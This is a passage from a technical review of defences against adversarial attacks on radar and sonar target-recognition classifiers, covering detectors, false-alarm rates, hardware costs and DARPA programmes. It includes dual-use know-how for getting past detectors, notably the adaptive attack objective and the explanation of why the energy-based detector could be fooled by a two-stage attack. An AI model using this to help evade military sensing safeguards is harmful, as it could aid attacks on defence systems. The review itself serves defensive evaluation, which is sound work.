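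The false-alarm rate could be much higher in use. In the 2021 SAR study described earlier, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on genuine MSTAR images from 97.7% to 86.2%. The networks with and without adversarial training must therefore classify at least 11.5% of genuine images differently, and each of those images would raise a false alarm. Wang and colleagues' breakdown by vehicle type also covers 5,172 attacked images, the same number as in their training and test sets combined. If their other results also pool the two sets, they include many images on which the networks give the same answer because both were trained on them.

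Detection also varied by target. The method caught 95% of all the attacked images in that breakdown, but only 80% of those showing the D7 bulldozer. Wang and colleagues tested only pixel attacks, and they report no attack designed to make both networks give the same wrong label.

### Distance from the training data

Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data. Distances between raw pixels say little about content, so these detectors usually compare features, the values that a network computes just before its final scores. A nearest-neighbour test measures the distance from the new image's features to the closest training image's. The Mahalanobis test uses

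(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ),

where v holds the new image's features, μ is the average for the class the network has chosen, and Σ describes how the features vary together. Dividing by this natural variation means that a shift counts for more in a direction in which genuine images hardly differ.

These tests work less well when the perturbation is confined to the target. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) reports that the AUROC of the Mahalanobis test and a related one fell by nearly 20% in the worst case when the attack could change only pixels on the vehicle. These attacks matter most because a perturbation spread over the whole image, though it disturbs the features more, is much harder to produce with real echoes.

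The study proposes a different score, the energy

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp fᵢ(x),

where fᵢ(x) is the network's score for class i before conversion to probabilities. The energy is low if any class has a high score. The detector flags high-energy images, on the theory that adversarial images fit no class well, with a threshold that lets 95% of genuine images through. It coped better than the distance tests with perturbations on the vehicle, especially after fine-tuning to widen the energy gap.

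The energy test did poorly against an iterative attack similar to PGD, except when that attack could change only the vehicle or its shadow. The study suggests that iterative attacks produce images more like the training data. A simpler explanation is that, under the energy formula, energy falls when any class score rises, even a wrong one, so an attack that produces a very confident wrong answer passes the test.

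*DoFA* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead examines which parts of an image affect the network's internal features. Speckle and large images make this slow, so the method searches for a scanning pattern that balances detection against computation. On FUSAR-Ship, it gave a higher AUROC than an existing detector under five attacks.

### Checks that use the sensor

All the detectors above start from one finished image. A radar can also image the target again from another angle, and an attacker then has to fool the classifier in every image without producing contradictory labels.

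Under the four-reflector attack by Lemeire and colleagues, three independent looks would all give wrong labels 33% of the time, as calculated earlier. If each wrong label were equally likely to be any of the other nine classes, all three looks would agree on the same wrong label only 0.4% of the time. But wrong labels may cluster, as they did when universal perturbations pulled other vehicles towards the T-72 and BMP-2. The three looks could therefore agree on a wrong label anywhere from 0.4% to 33% of the time, or above 33% if they are closely spaced.

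A strict agreement rule also rejects some genuine targets. If a classifier is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three looks right only 91% of the time, so up to 9% of genuine targets would raise an alarm. At the 22.8% accuracy that Shaya measured on new scenes, disagreement between looks would be normal. No published study appears to have tested a real multi-look check against an attacker.

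According to *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, perturbations do not persist consistently across generated views, so disagreement among the views could serve as an alarm. But generated views cannot fully substitute for new measurements of the target, because they all come from one received image.

A scattering-consistency check would test whether the bright points in an image could belong to the vehicle named by the label. The points should lie within the vehicle's outline, stay in the same places on it from one look to the next, and brighten and fade with angle as real surfaces do. A pixel perturbation would often fail this check, as would some simulated scatterers, such as those that the 2022 attack by Peng and colleagues can place in the radar shadow. A real reflector fixed to the vehicle would pass most of the check because its echo is physically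 real. Detecting it would require knowing that the vehicle should have no reflector there, which is difficult when genuine vehicles carry varying equipment.

*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* describes the tested method closest to detection, but the method corrects the label and does not flag the input as suspicious. The paper reports over 90% accuracy on MSTAR under weak perturbations and above 60% under stronger ones.

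A second sensor, such as a camera, also makes an attack harder, because a reflector that changes a radar image may not affect the camera's classifier, or may be plainly visible in the photograph. But both sensors must observe the same object at about the same time, and cameras fail at night and through cloud, when radar is most useful. Ordinary classification errors also cause false alarms. If the radar classifier is right 97% of the time and the camera classifier 90%, with independent errors, both are right only 87% of the time. None of the SAR detection studies above includes a second sensor, so their detection rates don't show how much one would add.

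### Nine true alarms in 509

A detector that does well in tests on equal numbers of genuine and attacked images can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 inputs are tampered with, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones (5% of the other 9,990 inputs), so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 17 hours to check them all.

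The detector by Ye and colleagues would do worse under the same assumption. It would raise 999 false alarms for every 7 to 9 true ones at its 10% setting, and about 2,000 for every 8 or 9 at its 20% setting. The lowest accuracy that Wang and colleagues report on MSTAR is 95.73%. In an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs, that accuracy allows a false-alarm rate of up to 8.5%, which would mean up to about 850 false alarms under the same assumption.

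For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. The usual MSTAR test set, with 2,425 images, is too small to establish such a low rate. A tester would need about 3,300 genuine images without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were tampered with, the detector in the example would raise 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so most alarms would be worth investigating. An operator could reasonably lower the threshold when other evidence suggests an attack, and raise it when attacks seem unlikely.

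Requiring a second check to raise an alarm before calling a person also helps if the two checks make independent mistakes. With the rates in the example, two such checks would leave about 25 false alarms and 8 true ones. However, a genuine vehicle with unusual equipment is likely to trigger both checks, so the actual reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

Rejecting every flagged input would remove the need for review, but it would discard about 500 genuine inputs. It would also help an attacker who only wants to stop the system from recognising a vehicle, since rejecting the input prevents recognition just as a wrong label does.

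### When the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker who knows the detector can include its score in the search and maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ s(x + δ)

within the budget. The first term rewards a wrong label, the second rewards a low suspicion score, and λ sets the balance. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind have often bypassed detectors that seemed reliable. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds.

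Feng and colleagues point to a 2022 proof by Tramèr that a good enough detector could be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose that a detector accepts genuine inputs, and that the classifier correctly labels every accepted input within ε of a genuine one. If an attacker moves a genuine input by at most ε/2, a program could search everything within ε/2 of the altered input for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is within that range. Any input the program finds is within ε of the original, so the classifier would label it correctly. The combined system would therefore be robust to changes of up to ε/2. The search would be far too slow to use, but the proof implies that claims of near-perfect detection deserve as much suspicion as claims of near-perfect robust accuracy.

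Of these SAR studies, only *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* reports an attack aimed at its own detector. Adding the energy to the attack's objective with λ = 0.1 reduced the attack's success rate to below 10%, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence of resistance.

The attack may have failed because of its objective, regardless of how good the detector is. The usual loss is −f_y + log Σᵢ exp fᵢ, and subtracting 0.1 times the energy adds another 0.1 log Σᵢ exp fᵢ. The derivative of the objective with respect to the correct class's score f_y is then 1.1p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. This is positive when p_y is above 0.91, so on an image that the network recognises confidently, the attack starts by making the correct answer stronger.

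Feng and colleagues avoided such conflicts with a two-stage attack that first looks for a wrong label, then lowers the uncertainty while staying within the original budget. The second stage of a similar attack on the energy detector would be easy, because raising the wrong class's score both lowers the energy and strengthens the wrong label.

### Attack, new vehicle or faulty sensor

An alarm shows that an input is unusual, which can happen without an attack. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) measured how often a nearest-neighbour test flags SAR images when there is no attacker. They trained networks on simulated images with heavy added noise and set the threshold to flag 1% of similar images. The table gives the range of results over four networks.

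| Images tested | Flagged as outliers (%) |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same added noise | 1.3–1.6 |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48.3–92.0 |
| Real MSTAR images at similar elevations | 15.8–32.1 |
| Real MSTAR images at about 30 degrees elevation | 81.6–95.6 |
| Photographs of small objects | 100 |

A detector set for a 1% false-alarm rate could flag up to a third of genuine images just because its reference images were simulated. It could flag nearly all of them if the elevation angle changed by about 15 degrees.

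The networks also labelled many outliers correctly, so an operator who discarded every outlier would lose those correct labels. The networks recognised the noise-free simulated images well, although the test flagged most of them. They did less well on the real images, fewer of which were flagged. At 30 degrees, the network with the most outliers was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot replace a measure of accuracy.

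New vehicle types cause a related problem. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) trained AConvNet on five MSTAR types and treated the other five as unknown. The network's confidence separated known from unknown vehicles fairly well, but much less distinctly when the two groups were swapped. A threshold tuned on one set of unknown vehicles may therefore fail on the next, and nobody can list in advance the vehicles a radar will detect. Lee and Kim instead use differences between pairs of feature vectors, so that clutter common to both images cancels. This helps only if the two scenes have similar clutter.

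In sonar, ordinary noise and interference can also make an input look unusual. Aubard and colleagues add that differences between sonar brands can mislead a network.

Comparing an object's score with those of other objects in the scene can narrow down the cause of a high score. A faulty receiver or a storm should raise the scores of most objects, while a perturbation aimed at one vehicle should raise mainly that vehicle's score. But a new type of vehicle would also raise only its own score, so this comparison cannot distinguish it from an attack.

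That decision falls to the reviewer, who needs more than the flagged image. Ye and colleagues observe that added scatterers are hard to see because people find SAR images difficult to interpret, so they produce a map of the pixels that contribute most to the label. Maps highlighting 50 pixels covered 55% to 91% of the added scatterers, and those highlighting 100 pixels covered 69% to 94%. But the method always highlights a fixed number of pixels, so a false alarm would produce a map much like that of an attack, only with the vehicle's own bright points marked. The tests did not measure whether the maps helped people make better decisions. A second look or a photograph would probably help a reviewer more.

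The reviewer's decision can also affect the classifier's later training. In *Incremental Learning in Synthetic Aperture Radar Images Using Openmax Algorithm*, Oveis, Giusti and colleagues fine-tune a SAR classifier on samples it marks as unknown, so that it can learn new classes without full retraining. If a reviewer mistakes an attacked image of a known vehicle for a new type, fine-tuning on that image would teach the classifier the wrong label.

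## The engineering cost of deploying the defences

A defence can add costs when engineers collect data or train the classifier, each time the classifier makes a decision, and whenever the system changes. Adversarial training adds most of its computation before the system enters service, while smoothing, generated views and Bayesian detectors add theirs to every decision. Researchers have published run times for radar classifiers but hardly any figures for measurement flights, testing or staff, so computing is the easiest cost to estimate, but it may not be the largest.

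### Labelled measurements

Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that few public SAR data sets have labelled targets, because the data are sensitive and expensive to collect, but they give no cost figure. Labelling an image requires knowing which vehicle is in it, and for a military target that usually means parking known vehicles in a field and flying a radar past them.

As described earlier, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy much more when labels are scarce. MSTAR's 2,747 training images cover only one depression angle. To cover three depression angles and four radar modes as densely, engineers would need about 33,000 images. Some of these would need no extra flights, since a processor can make a coarser image by discarding part of the bandwidth, and some radars record several polarisations at once. But a new depression angle requires another flight. Simulated images are cheaper,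 but Rainey and colleagues' results show how much they can differ from real ones.

### Training

A gradient pass runs a batch of images forward through the network, then works backward to find how the loss depends on the input or the weights. Ordinary training needs one gradient pass per batch, while adversarial training with 10-step PGD needs 11, ten to build the perturbation and one to update the weights.

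The computing time can rise by somewhat less than that. If the forward run takes one unit of work, working backward to the input takes about one more, and finding the derivatives for the weights takes about another. The ten attack passes don't need the weight derivatives. If the software skips those derivatives, a batch takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units instead of 3, or about 7.7 times as much work.

Even adversarial training takes little computing time for a small radar classifier. One forward run of Attn-CNN takes 5.85 × 10⁸ multiply-and-add steps, or about 1.2 billion arithmetic operations. Adversarial training needs the equivalent of 23 forward runs per image, so one pass through MSTAR's training set takes about 7.4 × 10¹³ operations. The graphics card that Wickramasinghe and colleagues used has a peak speed of 9.1 × 10¹³ operations per second. If it averaged a tenth of that, a hundred passes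 of adversarial training would take about 14 minutes, compared with just under two for ordinary training. The extra computation matters more with larger data sets and repeated trial runs. Training against scatterers is also slower, and Peng and colleagues weakened the attack they used in training to save time.

A defence imposes a more lasting burden if the robust network has to be larger, because a larger network takes longer to make each decision. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, compared networks of different sizes that identify a radio signal's modulation. Under a PGD attack with a tenth of the noise's power, an adversarially trained network scored 63.1% with 801,675 parameters and 50.8% with 230,699.

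They then trained the small network to imitate the large one's attention maps, which record how strongly the parts of a signal influence one another inside the network. This raised the small network's accuracy under the same attack by about 13 percentage points, roughly to the large network's level. The device in the field runs only the small network, but engineers have to train the large one first and keep running it while they train the small one.

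A robust radar network can be small. Even before compression, the 1 MB Two-Stream network did better under PGD than the 228 MB AlexNet.

### Shrinking a robust network

ARMOR, the framework by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, starts with an adversarially trained network, removes parts of it and fits the rest onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. It removes whole channels, each of which is the output of one filter in a layer. The program repeatedly removes the channel with the highest value of

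g / (S + a small constant),

where g is the predicted saving in hardware cost and S is the channel's importance. To estimate S, the program multiplies the channel's output by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output and averages over a batch of images. The result approximates how much the loss would change if the channel's output were zero. In a comparison with three other measures and random choice, this one usually preserved robustness best, especially when only a tenth of the arithmetic remained.

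The saving g comes from a mathematical model of the chip, because removing arithmetic doesn't always save time. Suppose the chip computes eight channels at once and a layer has 64, which takes eight rounds. Removing seven channels leaves 57, which still takes eight rounds. Removing one more cuts the number of rounds to seven. Each removal also gives the next layer one fewer input to process. The model's latency predictions for convolutional layers were within 2.5% of those from the chip maker's analysis software. At a given latency, networks pruned using the model were almost always more robust than those pruned by importance alone.

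After each removal, the program measures accuracy under 20-step PGD on a small set of images. It stops when this accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value, which for AlexNet is 3.8 percentage points. It saves several versions so engineers can choose between speed and robustness. Each saved version gets ten more rounds of adversarial training, and then the program reduces its weights from 32 bits to 8.

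Finally, ARMOR fills in a circuit template to match the chosen network. On a large chip, each layer has its own circuits, and data flow straight from one layer to the next. A small chip reuses one set of circuits for all the layers and keeps intermediate results in external memory.

The table gives MSTAR results for versions pruned to reduce arithmetic. Operations are multiply-and-add steps per image, in hundreds of millions, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255.

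| Network | Size before (MB) | Size after (MB) | Operations before | Operations after | Robust accuracy before (%) | Robust accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 228.1 | 12.5 | 2.36 | 0.77 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| Attn-CNN | 1.96 | 0.54 | 5.85 | 1.23 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| Two-Stream | 1.01 | 0.18 | 2.36 | 0.62 | 83.8 | 82.5 |

Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all three cases. The paper's headline size reduction is eighteenfold, for AlexNet. Pruning reduced the network to 50 MB, and storing the weights in 8 bits cut that to a quarter. But AlexNet was far larger than the task required. Even after compression, it is more than six times the size of the uncompressed Attn-CNN and slightly less robust, so an engineer short of memory would save more by choosing a different network.

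The finished network can lose more robustness than the 5% limit allows, because the program checks the limit on a small sample, before the extra training and the rounding. One version of Attn-CNN, pruned for speed on a smaller chip, scored 70.8% under PGD on the test images, a fall of 6.5% from its starting value. Another version pruned for speed scored 77.6%, better than the original, perhaps because of the extra training.

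Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested robustness only with PGD. ARMOR also uses PGD to decide when to stop pruning, so it could remove channels that help against other attacks, and the results would not show it. PGD also needs a workaround to attack an 8-bit network, because a rounded value changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. One common workaround is to compute the perturbation on the unrounded network. Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not explain how they handled this, and a poor workaround would make the 8-bit networks look more robust than they are.

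### How much faster is the chip?

ARMOR reports up to 68.1 times lower latency than a CPU and up to 6.4 times lower than a GPU, but both figures compare a compressed network on the FPGA with an uncompressed one on the other device. The table shows how much of this advantage remains for Attn-CNN on MSTAR when every device runs the pruned 8-bit network.

| Device | Uncompressed, time (ms) | Uncompressed, energy (mJ) | Compressed, time (ms) | Compressed, energy (mJ) |
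|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 10.177 | 791 | 4.361 | 339 |
| GPU | 2.822 | 197 | 0.492 | 28 |
| FPGA | – | – | 0.438 | 12 |

The FPGA's 6.4-fold speed advantage over the GPU shrinks to 1.12-fold when the GPU also runs the compressed network, and on the ship images the GPU was slightly faster. The FPGA's 68.1-fold advantage over the CPU, measured with AlexNet on ship images, falls to 8.5-fold when the CPU also runs the compressed network. Most of the GPU's improvement comes from the 8-bit weights, which alone reduced its time to 0.525 ms. Pruning helps the GPU little because its software handles irregular numbers of channels inefficiently, but it cut the FPGA's time from 1.080 to 0.438 ms.

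The FPGA still uses less than half as much energy as the GPU. However, Wickramasinghe and colleagues took the FPGA's power figure from the manufacturer's design tool and the GPU's from its monitoring software, so the two are not strictly comparable.

An earlier accelerator called SMART, designed without regard to robustness, was faster and used less energy. At the same clock speed, it ran Attn-CNN in 0.14 ms using 2.42 mJ, compared with 0.32 ms and 7.36 mJ for an ARMOR version. Wickramasinghe and colleagues call the gap marginal, although ARMOR took more than twice as long and used three times the energy. They attribute the gap to limiting the number of parallel circuits so that the design also fits small chips, which would mean that robustness itself did not slow the chip.

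A satellite or small aircraft would need one of those small chips, so the researchers repeated the test on the ZCU104, a development board with the same amount of on-chip memory as a current space-grade FPGA and about two thirds of its logic and arithmetic units. Pruning alone cut the latency of Attn-CNN, which already had 8-bit weights, from 17.4 ms to 5.0 ms, with robust accuracy of 73.8%. The version pruned for speed took 3.3 ms, but its robust accuracy was only 70.8%. These results make it plausible that a robust classifier could run in orbit, though a test on the space-grade chip itself is still needed to confirm the timing.

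### The cost of each decision

Adversarial training adds nothing to the cost of a decision if the network stays the same size. Randomized smoothing multiplies the cost by the number of votes. With ARMOR's figures for Attn-CNN, 1,000 votes taken one after another would need

1,000 × 0.438 ms ≈ 0.44 s and 1,000 × 12 mJ = 12 J

for each target. This is only an illustration, because nobody has built such a system. A real one would also have to generate about 16 million random numbers per target, and its network would need training on noisy images. On the other hand, a chip that streams data from layer to layer could probably start on one copy before finishing the last, and a GPU could process many copies together.

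Whether 0.44 seconds is too long depends on the number of targets. An aircraft flying at 100 m/s, 10 km from the scene, takes about five seconds to sweep the three degrees of viewing angle that an MSTAR-like image requires, so 0.44 seconds for one vehicle is a short delay. A scene with 100 vehicles would take 44 seconds and use 1,200 J. On the small board, at 5.0 ms per vote, the same scene would take more than eight minutes. Ten times as many votes would take ten times as long and, as shown earlier, enlarge the certified radius only a little.

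The defence that votes over ten generated views needs far fewer votes, but each one costs more. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* gives the cost of N views as

N × (C_g + C_f),

where C_g is the cost of generating a view and C_f the cost of classifying it. For N noisy copies, the cost is just N × C_f. Ten views therefore cost as much as 1,000 noisy copies if generating one view takes as much work as 99 classifications, or about 43 ms at ARMOR's speed. The study gives no run times. Its generator includes a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and runs a network repeatedly to turn it into an image, so the true cost could easily be higher than that.

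The study argues that the extra computing is worthwhile because generated views were more accurate than the same number of noisy copies. Each generated view takes more computing than a noisy copy, but a single view was also more accurate than 100 noisy copies under the weakest PGD attack (82.9% versus 59.6%). A system short of time could therefore use one view and keep much of the benefit, at least against attackers who don't know about the generator.

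Ye and colleagues do not state T, the number of times their Bayesian detector classifies each image. With T = 20, the classification alone would take about 9 ms and 0.24 J at ARMOR's speed, a fiftieth of the time and energy needed for 1,000 votes. However, the detector would not fit ARMOR's design easily, because ARMOR loads one fixed set of weights into the chip's memory, whereas a Bayesian network needs a new set for every pass, and the usual way of storing the weight distribution takes two numbers per weight. The maps that highlight suspicious pixels also need backward passes, which ARMOR's circuits do not perform.

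Checking whether blurring an image changes its label takes only two classifications and some filtering. A second radar look from a different angle also takes little computing, but the aircraft has to fly to a new position. For a target 10 km away, changing the viewing angle by 15 degrees requires flying about 2.6 km, which takes 26 seconds at 100 m/s. During that time, the target may move and the radar operator may need the beam for something else.

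### Updates, acceptance tests and reviewers

Engineers have to update a classifier when vehicles gain new equipment or radars gain new modes. Retraining the network is only the first step. If ARMOR's pruning then leaves a different number of channels, engineers need a new circuit configuration as well as new weights. A Bayesian detector needs a new threshold, since retraining changes the scores. Even a software update that alters how the processor scales images can change what an ε of 8/255 means physically, so the earlier robustness figures would no longer apply.

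Setting a threshold takes more data than the research suggests. Ye and colleagues used 50 genuine and 50 attacked images. If 5 of 50 genuine images exceed a threshold, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. Lowering the threshold always catches at least as many attacks, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit. A defender could find it using only genuine images, and would need simulated attacks only to measure the detection rate.

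Standard acceptance tests take little computing. Running 20-step PGD on all 2,425 MSTAR test images would take a graphics card well under a minute, estimated the same way as for training. Certifying them with 1,000 votes each would take about 18 minutes at ARMOR's speed. Designing an adaptive attack for each defence is the expensive part, because it requires specialists and has no fixed end point. The attack may also need to be redesigned when the defence changes.

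Testing the defences also requires many genuine images. The false-alarm test described earlier uses 3,300, so repeating it for every combination of three depression angles and four radar modes would take about 40,000, more than the 33,000 needed to train the classifier on the same conditions. The tester can't reuse the training images, because a network responds differently to images it was trained on.

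Reviewers are a continuing cost. At its 10% setting, Ye and colleagues' detector would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms per 10,000 inputs, which would take 33 hours to review at two minutes each. If the radar produced that many inputs every day, the detector would need more than four full-time reviewers, who could easily cost more than all the computing described above.

### Public programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), funded research on defences. According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defences tend to work only against particular attacks, and the programme sought ones that would work against broad categories of attack.

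GARD also produced free tools that reduce the work of testing. Armory is a virtual testbed for repeatable evaluations, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is software for evaluating and defending classifiers. The APRICOT data set helps researchers test physical patches against object detectors, and evaluators can practise on a set of deliberately simple defences from Google. A radar or sonar team would probably still have to supply its own model of echoes or sound.

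Intel described the part of DARPA's GARD programme that it led with Georgia Tech as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DARPA's public page on GARD gives neither a total budget nor test results.

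The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), funds attacks on military systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a single 24-month phase and explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in the laboratory, with full control over the data and access to the model. DARPA's *SABER* page concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". This is consistent with the radar and sonar research, which has no published field trials.

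DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes better defences from the work the programme funds, although the attackers will share what they learn with the teams whose systems they test. Participants in the exercises need a secret-level clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so some findings may never become public.

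The programme's schedule gives an idea of what realistic testing involves. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two planned nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone, each with four rounds of experiments. DARPA expects every round to last at least seven days, for a total of at least 56 days across both exercises. Neither exercise tests radar target recognition or includes sonar. The ground vehicle's sensors include radar, but its test measures how fast it drives, and the drone test measures how often the drone completes its mission.

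Two contracts have become public. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported one worth $3.9 million. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a commercial copy of a government notice, lists what appears to be a second, worth about $4.7 million, but does not name the recipient. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises.

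Bastian's measure of success could still be useful to people who design defences for radar. It scores the attacking team as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on normalised scales, and the weights θ add up to 1. With equal weights, an attack that cuts a vehicle's speed by 40% scores the same as one that cuts it by 20% but has a normalised cost 0.2 lower. Robust accuracy leaves out the attacker's time and cost. A defence that eventually fails but forces the attacker to spend months on measurements may be worth having, and studies that report only robust accuracy can't show this.

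### The defences compared

The table summarises the main evidence for each defence and what deploying it would require. Results are for MSTAR unless the table names another data set, and the times for smoothing and the Bayesian detector are the estimates above.

| Defence | Protection shown | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 75–84% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | About 8 to 11 times the training computation; nothing extra per decision | No meaningful protection against an added scatterer |
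| Adversarial training with scatterers | 80.8% accuracy with one simulated scatterer, 46.3% with three | A scatterer search during training | Accuracy under PGD fell to 13.4% |
| PGD training with compression (Wickramasinghe and colleagues) | 73–82% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | Pruning, extra training and a chip configuration for each version; 0.2–0.4 ms per decision | Tested only with PGD |
| Adversarial retraining for side-scan sonar | Median tolerated pixel change rose from 0.73% to 1.37% on harbour-wall images | One round of retraining on stored examples | The detector found far fewer walls |
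| Randomized smoothing | A certified radius of about 2.46σ from 1,000 unanimous votes | About 0.44 s and 12 J per target | The radius is far too small to cover a scatterer |
| Interval bounds | 35.8% certified accuracy at 8/255 on small photographs | Special training and a large loss of clean accuracy | No published result for radar or sonar |
| Ten generated views | 94% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tried, 86% with three scatterers | Training a generator, then ten generations and ten classifications per target | No adaptive attack and no certificate |
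| Bayesian detector (Ye and colleagues) | Caught 66–86% of scatterer attacks at a 10% false-alarm rate | About 9 ms per target with 20 passes, plus reviewers | No test against an attacker who targets the detector |
| Comparing labels before and after a blur | Would catch nearly all C&W attacks | Two classifications per target | Misses most scatterer attacks |
| Several radar looks | None measured | Flying time and radar time | No published test against an attacker |
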